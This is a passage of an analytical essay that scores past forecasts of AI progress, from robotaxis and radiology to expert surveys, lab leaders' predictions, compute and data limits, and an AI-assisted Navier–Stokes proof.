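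Musk correctly said in 2019 that regulators would not allow Tesla's robotaxis everywhere in 2020, but the software was not ready for use anywhere by then.

### The rest of the job

Mousa cites a study of three hospitals in 2012 in which radiologists spent 36% of their time interpreting images. They spent the rest on other work, such as supervising examinations, advising other doctors and teaching. If AI took over all the reading, the same staff could handle about 1.56 times as many scans (1/0.64), assuming the other work grows in proportion. Hospitals would then need fewer radiologists only if the number of scans grew by less than 56%.

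It could easily grow by more. In the early 2000s, when digital systems replaced film and made reading faster, imaging per insured patient in the United States rose 60% in eight years, though faster reading was not the only cause. The 36% figure is also old and covers only hospital staff. A radiologist who reads scans from home all day does less of the other work and is easier to replace.

Matthew Callstrom, Mayo's head of radiology, says his department never expected AI to replace radiologists because it knew how much the job involved. He said this nine years later, but Mayo's hiring fits his account. Taxi drivers also do more than drive. When a passenger leaves a Waymo's door open, the company pays someone about $20 to close it.

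### How far the two cases generalize

People retell these two forecasts because they failed, so they are not a fair sample of predictions about AI at work. Both concern jobs in which a mistake can kill someone. Automation can go much further where mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. Mousa notes that machines make 94% of the decisions about removing harmful posts on Facebook and 98% on Instagram. AI coding agents have also spread faster than driverless cars, partly because programmers can test the agents' work before using it.

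A missed deadline also does not mean that workers' jobs are safe. In January 2024 the Los Angeles Times wrote that robotaxi skeptics felt "ultimately validated" after the authorities ordered driverless cars off the streets. Less than three years later, Waymo was giving half a million rides a week.

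## 2022–2026: Dated forecasts are scored

Since 2022, forecasting researchers have put the same questions about AI to many people in advance and scored every answer, including the dull ones. This is a fairer test than retelling famous failures. The dates in some lab leaders' predictions have also passed, so those predictions can now be checked.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were mostly experts on dangers such as AI, pandemics and nuclear war. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to persuade one another. The tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

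By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the average probability that each group had assigned to four AI results that came true:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
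| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The four results were not independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which raised all four scores together, so the forecasters made something closer to one large mistake than four separate ones. If the results had been independent, the chance of seeing all four would have been about 1 in 32,000 under the superforecasters' probabilities and about 1 in 500 under the experts'.

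An earlier experiment found the same error. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher, collected forecasts of benchmark scores between 2021 and 2023. According to Sarma and colleagues, both AI experts and superforecasters at first predicted scores that were too low. By the second year the AI experts' forecasts had improved, but the superforecasters' were still too low.

Practitioners as a group also underestimated the pace of progress. In the 2022 survey by Grace and colleagues, AI researchers expected that models would not be able to write simple Python code until around 2027. A year later they moved the date up to 2025, though models could arguably write such code already, as 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out.

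### Why simple rules beat individual forecasters

Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than a sample of the educated public. But the typical participant did worse than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue.

This is partly because many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 3% chance to each of ten disasters, and the no-change rule gives each of them zero. The usual penalty is the square of the error. If no disaster happens, the forecaster's penalty is 10 × 0.03² = 0.009 and the rule's is zero, so the rule scores better. If one happens, the penalties are about 0.95 and 1, so the forecaster scores better, and by a wider margin. Three years is too short to tell whether 3% was reasonable.

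Other questions were about quantities that change slowly. Both superforecasters and experts expected the removal of carbon dioxide from the air by machines to accelerate. Superforecasters predicted 0.32 million tons for 2024 and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

The median forecast of all participants was much more accurate than a typical individual's, because people's errors partly cancel. It was perhaps slightly better than the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation.

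These results cover energy, weapons and disease as well as AI, so they don't establish that trend lines would have predicted the AI scores. They are also little help in deciding whom to believe about the long run, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risks facing humanity by 2100.

### The AI Digest survey for 2025

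Around the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the year ahead. The 421 who answered came mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that human-level AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

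Epoch AI compared the survey respondents' median forecasts with the results. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 reasoning model, which raised three of the starting scores.

| Question | Starting figure (after o3) | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine learning research problems (1 = human experts' baseline) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairs to real software | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
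| Cybench: hacking contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts were close on research problems and mathematics, somewhat high on software repairs, and too low on computer tasks and hacking. Some respondents had expected companies to withhold good hacking scores because publishing them would invite scrutiny. The no-change rule that did so well in the 2022 tournament would have been less accurate than the median forecast on revenue and all five benchmarks. On software repairs, it would have been off by 9 points even if it started from the higher score after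 o3, compared with 7 points for the forecasters. It would have been much more accurate than the median forecast on public concern, which hardly changed.

The revenue forecast was about half the true figure, partly because its starting point used OpenAI's outdated revenue from August 2024. By December the three companies' combined revenue rate was about $6.4 billion. Applying the median forecast's implied growth of 3.4 times to that figure gives about $22 billion, which closes two-fifths of the gap. The rest is because revenue grew almost fivefold in a year, faster than even this optimistic group expected.

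People who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark results about as well as people who expected it later. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* suggests that, since the group was about right on benchmarks, a naive reading would put human-level AI on track for the group's median of 2030. But the scores support the later dates just as much. Forecasters can agree about next year's test results and still disagree about how closely those results relate to human-level AI.

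### The expert panel and its median of 2050

The Forecasting Research Institute began its monthly Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in June 2025 and will run it for three years. It started with more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and specialists in AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also answer its questions.

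In the spring 2026 round, the Forecasting Research Institute defined AGI as a commercial system that meets two conditions:

- it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
- it costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labor.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happens, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047.

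The condition makes the headline date earlier than an ordinary median would be. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 0.50/0.80 = 62.5%, which is halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% around 2057. This date is approximate because medians of separate answers don't combine exactly. The same calculation gives an overall chance of 20% by 2039.

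Lab leaders gave much earlier dates. In January 2025 Dario Amodei expected systems better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. That August Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a range of five to ten years. None of them used the panel's definition, but Amodei's wording is at least as demanding, so different definitions can't easily explain a gap of more than twenty years.

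In the panel's first three rounds, the public's median forecast implied less progress than the experts expected in 71% of the comparisons and more in 21%. Walsh found the opposite in 2017, but his readers had come to the survey from a story about a victory for AI, while the institute weighted its public sample to resemble the American population.

The panel's short-range forecasts have tended to be too low. In late 2025 the median expert predicted that the top score on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI*. One reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 14% and 33% differed by about three problems.

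The spring 2026 round also included a question on *time horizons*, the length of task that a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person takes. At an 80% success rate, the longest was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on April 20. Experts expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. On May 8 the research organization METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which passed the public's forecast and nearly reached the other two with more than seven months left. On a longer-range question from the panel's first rounds, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous mathematics problems.

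Superforecasters now expect some milestones sooner than experts do, although they were more doubtful than experts in 2022. Their median forecast for when AI will reach an eight-hour time horizon at 80% success is 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

Later rounds have focused on the consequences of AI progress. In the summer of 2026, panelists forecast what would happen if progress by 2030 were slow or rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expects rich economies to grow by 5% a year in 2050 if progress is rapid, compared with about 2% recently. Such forecasts can be right or wrong about the economy, but they don't predict when AI will become practical.

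### A percentage that was not a probability

The panel's survey described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, then asked experts what share of panelists would choose each one in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. In the rapid scenario, AI could write prize-worthy novels and outcompete any software engineer. The experts' figure for that scenario was 23%. The panel's first report presented this as the chance of rapid progress by 2030, which the survey had not asked for.

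The two questions can have very different answers. An expert might see a 10% chance of rapid progress, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share choosing "rapid" is then 0.10 × 90% + 0.90 × 20% = 27%, almost three times the expert's own probability.

In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the pseudonymous blogger titotal says many panelists probably misread the question too, and at least one superforecaster admitted doing so. The institute corrected its wording but defended the question's design, arguing that the panel's votes can be counted in 2030, while a forecast of "rapid progress" can't be scored objectively. The institute also said its main findings rested on several pieces of evidence. That is a fair defense of the report as a whole, but the 23% figure can't be used to measure what experts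 believed.

Critics also objected that even the "slow" description was ambitious, since it included household robots that could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had no lower option to choose.

### Amodei on 90% of the code

Lab leaders rarely define their terms as carefully as survey writers do. In March 2025, Amodei said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* that AI would be writing 90% of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where it wrote essentially all of it. The six-month deadline passed in September 2025.

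Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, but if he meant everyone's, the forecast failed. That fall, The Information asked Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, to grade the forecast, and Claude gave it an F.

Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* (2025) took Amodei's prediction to mean code at Anthropic, the more generous reading. In October 2025 he told an interviewer that the prediction was "absolutely true" within the company, then added that this applied to many teams, "not uniformly". Redwood, an AI safety organization, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code company-wide.

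A year later Anthropic gave a figure in the documents for its stock market listing. Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the company's code in September 2026, as Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports. The verdict depends on what counts as code:

| What counts | Share written by AI | Verdict on the six-month deadline |
|---|---|---|
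| All code, everywhere | well under 90% in fall 2025 | wrong |
| Code that Anthropic's staff added to shared software | about 50% in October 2025 | wrong |
| Any useful code at Anthropic, including scripts run once | closer to 90% than to 50% in October 2025 | possibly right |
| "Contributions" to Anthropic's code | over 90% in September 2026 | reached at most a year late |

Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not define a contribution, which might be a line or a whole set of changes. The definition seems to matter, because Anthropic also said that each engineer's daily volume of code had grown more than 45-fold since 2024. If people still wrote 10% of that by hand, each engineer would be typing at least 4.5 times as much code as in 2024, yet Anthropic says its engineers increasingly direct and review the work instead.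 Claude's share would have to be about 98% (1 − 1/45) for handwritten code not to have increased. Either the true share is well above 90% or the two figures count different things.

The second part of the forecast, "essentially all" code by March 2026, is harder to grade because Amodei said only that it "may" happen. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), whose writer had marked the date expecting to laugh at the forecast, concludes that AI probably was generating 90% or more of new lines of code by then, and that Amodei was wrong only in making the claim sound too simple.

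Amodei had also said that programmers would still have to decide what to build and whether a design was secure, and that they would become more productive until AI could do those things too. Anthropic's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. The share of code written by AI is therefore a poor measure of how many people a company needs.

Redwood took Amodei's "three to six months" to mean about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for a later date. A skeptic who gave 80% to a later date had put 0.80/0.35 = 2.3 times as much probability on what happened. That advantage is modest, and it would take several such misses to make a strong case that a forecaster is unreliable. Redwood was more troubled that Amodei had said the forecast came true when it hadn't.

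### Altman, Musk and Kokotajlo

In January 2025 Altman wrote that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous site that uses AI models to check its verdicts, counts this as a miss. That seems too harsh on the claim about joining the workforce, since programmers were already giving whole tasks to coding agents in 2025. Redwood estimates that AI was writing half of Anthropic's shared code by that fall, so the claim about company output was arguably true of at least one company, though an AI company is hardly typical. As with Amodei's twelve-month forecast, Altman's forecast isn't clearly wrong because it said "might".

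Elon Musk's forecasts left less room for error. In December 2024 he wrote that AI was increasingly likely to surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. It did not, because a machine with every human mental ability could have driven a car wherever people can, and Tesla's software could not. Musk also put the chance that AI would exceed all humans combined by 2030 at about 100%.

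Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, has revised his dates in public. In April 2025 he and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research and soon far surpasses people. The accompanying forecast gave only about a 25% chance that AI would match the best human programmers in 2027, according to 80,000 Hours, though readers often took the title as a firm prediction. Kokotajlo's own median estimate for AGI was 2028 when the story came out, and by November 2025 he was saying "around 2030". In the year to February 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus also moved about two years later, to 2033.

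Kokotajlo's short-range record is good. He placed 41st of 413 in the AI Digest survey for 2025. His least accurate forecast was for RE-Bench, where he expected faster progress than occurred. RE-Bench measures AI's ability to do AI research, and the story in *AI 2027* depends on that ability.

### Do builders know more, or gain more?

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit, thinks AI lab leaders have been more right about recent progress than any other group, though too optimistic. It attributes part of their optimism to two causes: optimists are more likely to end up leading labs, and bold forecasts help them raise money.

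The misses by Amodei and Musk suggest that better information isn't the whole explanation, since someone who simply knew more should sometimes be too early and sometimes too late. Their predictions whose dates have passed were all too early, while the panels and surveys were mostly too late about AI's abilities. The sample is small, and people choose which claims to remember, but the pattern fits what selection and incentives would produce.

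In the expert panel's first three rounds, industry experts, computer scientists, economists and policy specialists gave similar forecasts. Only 7.8% of the comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 5%. If inside knowledge were the main reason for early dates, people who work in the industry should share some of the leaders' optimism. However, only about 20 of the panelists worked at leading AI companies, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

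The leaders have a clear financial reason to sound optimistic. Anthropic told investors that each version of Claude helps build the next, which continuously speeds up the company's work. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that this loop is the core of the business plan and that the company has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing. Investors would be less likely to fund that computing if they didn't expect AGI until 2050.

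The same commitments are evidence that the leaders mean what they say, since a company that has promised to buy so much computing will suffer badly if progress stalls. Amodei's optimism also came before most of the money. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders became convinced when models cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They expected such models to help people write code and earn billions of dollars within five years, which they did. This is his own account, given afterwards, and the 2020 paper he co-wrote gave formulas for prediction error, not revenue. Still, his early optimism is easier to explain by selection than by salesmanship. People who already believed in rapid progress founded the companies, which then gave them a reason to keep predicting it.

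In 2026 Amodei told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take "a year or two", though he might not have predicted its strength in code. That margin would be excellent for a forecast of human-level AI decades ahead, but it is several times the length of a three-to-six-month forecast.

Redwood would like chief executives to make more forecasts for the next three to twelve months, with clear conditions for success, such as which software tasks AI will finish without help. It also worried that criticizing Amodei's forecast might give executives a reason to stop making forecasts.

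## 2023–2026: Does AI still need a breakthrough?

Several lab leaders who expect AGI within a few years assume that existing methods will produce it. Many researchers doubt this. When the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) asked its community whether "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI, 76% of those who answered called this "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

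The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in academia and 19% in corporate research, 53% were in North America, and about a fifth were students. Respondents could skip topics, and only about 55% answered the questions on reasoning, so the 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people. About 62% of those who answered the reasoning questions thought that human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic, as in older AI such as expert systems.

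The question did not define "current approaches". TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* describes them as adding more computing power and data to current models, which is narrower, since "approaches" might include new ways of training. The question also had no date, so the 76% is evidence about methods but little evidence about timing. A researcher who thinks AGI needs one new idea would have answered "unlikely" whether they expected it next year or in 2100.

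Rodney Brooks, Oren Etzioni and Stuart Russell were among the 24 researchers on the panel behind the report. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* lists the gaps the panel identified: long-term planning, continual learning, a structured memory of past events, causal reasoning, and dealing with the physical world.

### What the skeptics say is missing

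Individual skeptics name different gaps.

| Who | When | What AI lacks | Tested since? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yann LeCun | January 2022 | a model of the physical world, which he thinks text cannot provide | his own example failed |
| Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist | March 2022 | reliable reasoning, which he thinks requires explicit symbols and rules | yes, and still a weakness |
| François Chollet, an AI researcher | June 2024 | the ability to solve unfamiliar problems | yes, with large gains on his own puzzles |
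| Demis Hassabis | 2025 | perhaps one or two more breakthroughs | too vague to test |
| Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI | October 2025 | continual learning, among other things | no agreed test |
| Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's creators | November 2025 | people's ability to generalize from little experience | no agreed test |

In 2022 LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that no text explains that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly by the following year. LeCun had chosen the example himself, though he can still argue that describing a moving table is much easier than controlling a robot that moves one.

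Chollet's test consists of colored-grid puzzles, each with its own rule that the solver has to work out from a few examples. In June 2024 the best general-purpose language models solved only about 5% to 10% of them, and Chollet helped launch a $1 million prize for beating the test. That December OpenAI's o3 scored about 76%. Chollet accepted this as a real advance, though not as AGI, and released harder puzzles.

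Reliability remains a problem. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the organization tested six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its staff's work. None of them met its standard for an employee.

*Continual learning* means picking up new knowledge and skills while working, as an employee does, instead of only when engineers retrain the model. Many experts on LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, considered it the main unsolved problem. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert predicted that 55% of the panel would still call continual learning and self-monitoring a serious limitation in 2030. The median predictions were 30% for shallow reasoning and 20% for long-term memory.

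In 1977 McCarthy said the missing ideas might take five to 500 years. People who now say something is missing give much narrower estimates: five to ten years for Hassabis, about ten for Karpathy, and five to 20 for Sutskever. Karpathy considers the remaining problems difficult but tractable, so he is forecasting hard work rather than insight. All three could answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question and still expect AGI before the LEAP experts' median of 2050.

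On the other side, Altman wrote in January 2025 that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI. Amodei told Patel in February 2026 that continual learning might not be a barrier, because broad training and a long working memory could make up for its absence. Both men's companies sell systems built with existing methods, but LeCun and Sutskever have also founded companies that will be worth more if those methods fall short.

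### How long money, chips and power can keep growing

If existing methods are enough, when AI becomes practical depends on how long their inputs keep growing. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of training the largest models rises 3.5-fold a year, while a dollar buys 1.49 times as much chip performance each year. Together, these rates imply that training compute grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured fivefold growth. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of that growth comes from higher spending.

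Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, by about the end of 2028 it would be spending $1 trillion a year, roughly what all companies together now invest in AI chips and data centers.

The computing capacity added by new AI chips is growing 2.5-fold a year, while the largest training run is growing fivefold. If both trends continue, the largest run's share of new capacity will double every year. Starting from 2%, it would need all of a year's new chips in less than six years, leaving none for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that scaling could continue only if the construction of computing capacity accelerated, which would require dramatic changes in the economy.

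Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power needed to train the most capable models was doubling every year, while AI hardware was becoming about 40% more energy-efficient. Together, those trends explain 2.8-fold annual growth in training compute (2 × 1.4). Longer training runs probably explain much of the rest, and companies cannot keep lengthening them for many years. The largest known data center has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, and Meta expects to have one equal to 3.7 million by January 2028, which would be growth of about 2.2-fold a year.

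Training runs may already have slowed. In mid-2026 the largest known run was still that of Grok 4, released in July 2025. Fivefold growth would have produced a run of about 2.5×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP by then. Companies now disclose less, so a larger run may exist. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from early 2026, also says that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If so, progress continued after the growth of training runs slowed, so it did not depend only on larger runs.

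Epoch AI still thinks the main trends can continue through 2030. The calculations above suggest that they can continue for a few years but not for decades, which matters most to forecasters who predict dates after 2030.

### When human text runs out

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates that language models will use up the stock of good public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, between 2026 and 2032. Epoch AI, which published the estimate, puts the 90% range for the stock at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens.

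Even a tenfold range in the stock of text changes the date by only about three years. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained on *D* tokens has *D*/20 parameters, so its training takes:

6 × *D* × *D*/20 = 0.3*D*<sup>2</sup> FLOP

| Stock of text | Compute for a model that uses all of it | Multiple of Grok 4's compute | Years after Grok 4, at fivefold growth |
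|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trillion tokens | 3×10<sup>27</sup> FLOP | 6 | 1.1 |
| 300 trillion tokens | 2.7×10<sup>28</sup> FLOP | 54 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 trillion tokens | 3×10<sup>29</sup> FLOP | 600 | 4.0 |

Based on these figures, companies would run out of training text between 2026 and 2029. A company that trains smaller models on more text, as Meta did with Llama 3, would run out sooner. If growth in compute has slowed, the text will last longer.

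Running out of text need not stop progress. Villalobos and colleagues suggested that companies could use *synthetic data*, which models generate, as well as data from other fields and methods that learn more from each example. Training a small model to imitate a larger one can also save much of the compute. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of the model it learned from, with 3% of the training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so imitation reduces the compute needed for an existing ability without necessarily creating a new one.

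Banko and Brill found a related problem in 2001, when training their programs on the programs' own labels improved accuracy at first and then reduced it. Synthetic data is safer when something other than the model can check it. A computer can run code or compare a math answer with the correct one, but it has no equally good way to check a business plan.

### How much algorithmic progress depends on scale

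Researchers disagree much more about algorithmic progress than about compute:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, puts it at about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.
- *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of roughly three- to fourfold.
- Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% range from twofold to 50-fold.
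- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds 16- to 60-fold.

These estimates partly measure different things. MIRI's figure measures how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. A developer who is catching up can learn from the earlier model's output, which the first developer to reach that level could not do. Epoch AI suggests in its newsletter that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

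*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tried to trace where the gains in efficiency came from. An earlier study had estimated that language models' methods became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its parts with older versions, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most changes made less than a twofold difference, and together they made less than a tenfold difference.

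Then they compared transformers of several sizes with LSTMs, the type of network that many researchers used for text before 2017. Transformers had a larger advantage at larger scale. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3×10<sup>16</sup>. Extending these curves to the compute of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain in all. The change from LSTMs to transformers supplied a factor of 352, and Chinchilla's better balance of model size and text supplied 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total:

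(ln 352 + ln 3.7) / ln 3,360 = 0.88

The LSTM experiments stopped below 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP, but the result is extrapolated to models trained with about a million times as much compute. The experiments also left out most improvements in data and all training after the first stage.

If the result holds, it partly supports both camps. The biggest gain came from one invention, the transformer, as the breakthrough camp would expect. But most of that gain came later, as companies spent more on compute, and didn't require another idea as important.

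It also means that forecasters should not treat compute and algorithms as independent. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. Then growth in compute falls to 2.5-fold:

| What happens to algorithmic progress | Growth in effective compute per year | Years to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No slowdown in compute | 15-fold | 2.6 |
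| Compute slows, algorithms still improve threefold | 7.5-fold | 3.4 |
| Compute slows, and all algorithmic progress depends on scale | 4.7-fold | 4.5 |

In the last case, algorithms improve threefold when compute grows fivefold, so they improve only 1.87-fold when compute grows 2.5-fold. A forecast that leaves out this dependence will be too early if compute growth slows.

### Whether reasoning models were a breakthrough

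The reasoning models that OpenAI released in September 2024 learned partly by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. In its simplest form, the training works like this:

1. The model writes many attempted solutions to a problem whose answer the developers know.
2. A program checks the final answers.
3. Training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely.
4. The process repeats with other problems.

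This works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>64</sup>. This is 0.6% when *p* is 0.01%, 47% when it is 1%, and 99.9% when it is 10%. So a weak model learns almost nothing from hard problems, while a better one learns quickly. Years of ordinary scaling had raised *p* enough to make the method useful.

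Like AlexNet, reasoning models were a new combination of existing techniques that worked at large scale. Reinforcement learning was decades old, and researchers had shown by 2022 that language models do better when they write out intermediate steps.

This training had a much larger effect than a routine improvement. Epoch AI's capability index rose about 28 points in two years, compared with the 12 points it would have risen at the pace of models without the training. Someone who extended the old trend in the summer of 2024 would have missed more than half the progress, so the breakthrough view was right that the timing of new ideas can upset a trend.

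But this new idea made progress faster than expected, as Yudkowsky had argued such ideas might. It also spread quickly. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to catch up with OpenAI's first reasoning model, using less training compute. The idea was probably a breakthrough that scaling had made easy to find, which weakens the case for expecting a long wait whenever AI needs a new idea. But it doesn't guarantee another such jump, and according to Epoch AI's newsletter, there is too little public data on this later stage of training to establish a trend.

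### The expert panel's Millennium Prize forecast

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute chose seven unsolved problems and offered $1 million for a solution to each. Between August 18 and September 15, 2025, LEAP asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve one of them or substantially help solve one. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-wrote the panel's report, later explained his own answers in an interview with Reynolds, *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

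| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 80% |

Many of the experts with low forecasts thought the problems required "deep conceptual breakthroughs" that current kinds of AI could not make. Some said solving them would take entirely new architectures. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about the problems. Experts with high forecasts often cited Hassabis, who said in January 2025 that Google DeepMind and a group of mathematicians were close to solving one, perhaps within a year and a half.

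On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, which ran on an unreleased model. The agents proved that the equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit. The proof passed a check in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step.

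The proof came less than a year after the survey closed. The median expert's 10% chance of a proof by the end of 2027 works out to about 4% for the first year if spread evenly over the period. Hassabis's date was off by about two months, although a rival company solved the problem.

The experts may still score well for 2027 under the question's formal rules. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) counts a solution only if the Clay Institute reports it. If people solved the problem with AI's help, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that AI's contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. The Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before recognizing a solution. Mayland noticed this rule and cut his figure for 2027 almost to zero. A "yes" by then required a published solution by the end of 2025,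 so the experts who gave 10% had probably overlooked the rule or expected an exception. The question for 2030 can still resolve as "yes".

Forecasters elsewhere also expected a longer wait. In mid-2026, the median forecast for the Metaculus question *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) was December 2035. Only 17 people had answered, and they were forecasting a harder achievement, in which an AI worked independently and its proof appeared in a journal.

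### What the Navier–Stokes proof refutes

The pessimistic panelists combined two claims: the problems needed a conceptual breakthrough, and current AI could not supply one. The proof leaves three possibilities:

- AI made the breakthrough, so the second claim was wrong.
- The problem did not need one, so the first claim was wrong for Navier–Stokes.
- People supplied the central idea and AI did the rest.

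The third possibility is serious. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working in his spare time, had just solved three closely related problems with the help of a language model. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that OpenAI started after hearing rumors of an Anthropic effort, and that it used the same broad approach, which Buckmaster says almost nobody else was pursuing. OpenAI denies having seen the pair's unpublished work. Even if the approach came from people, completing a proof takes much more than a broad approach, and the pessimists had also doubted that AI could do the rest.

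It is harder to settle whether AI needed a new architecture, because the OpenAI model that completed the task is not public and nobody outside the company can check what was new in it. Buckmaster said that a mathematician and a language model could now do work like his own in a month, which suggests that the methods behind existing models provide most of what is needed.

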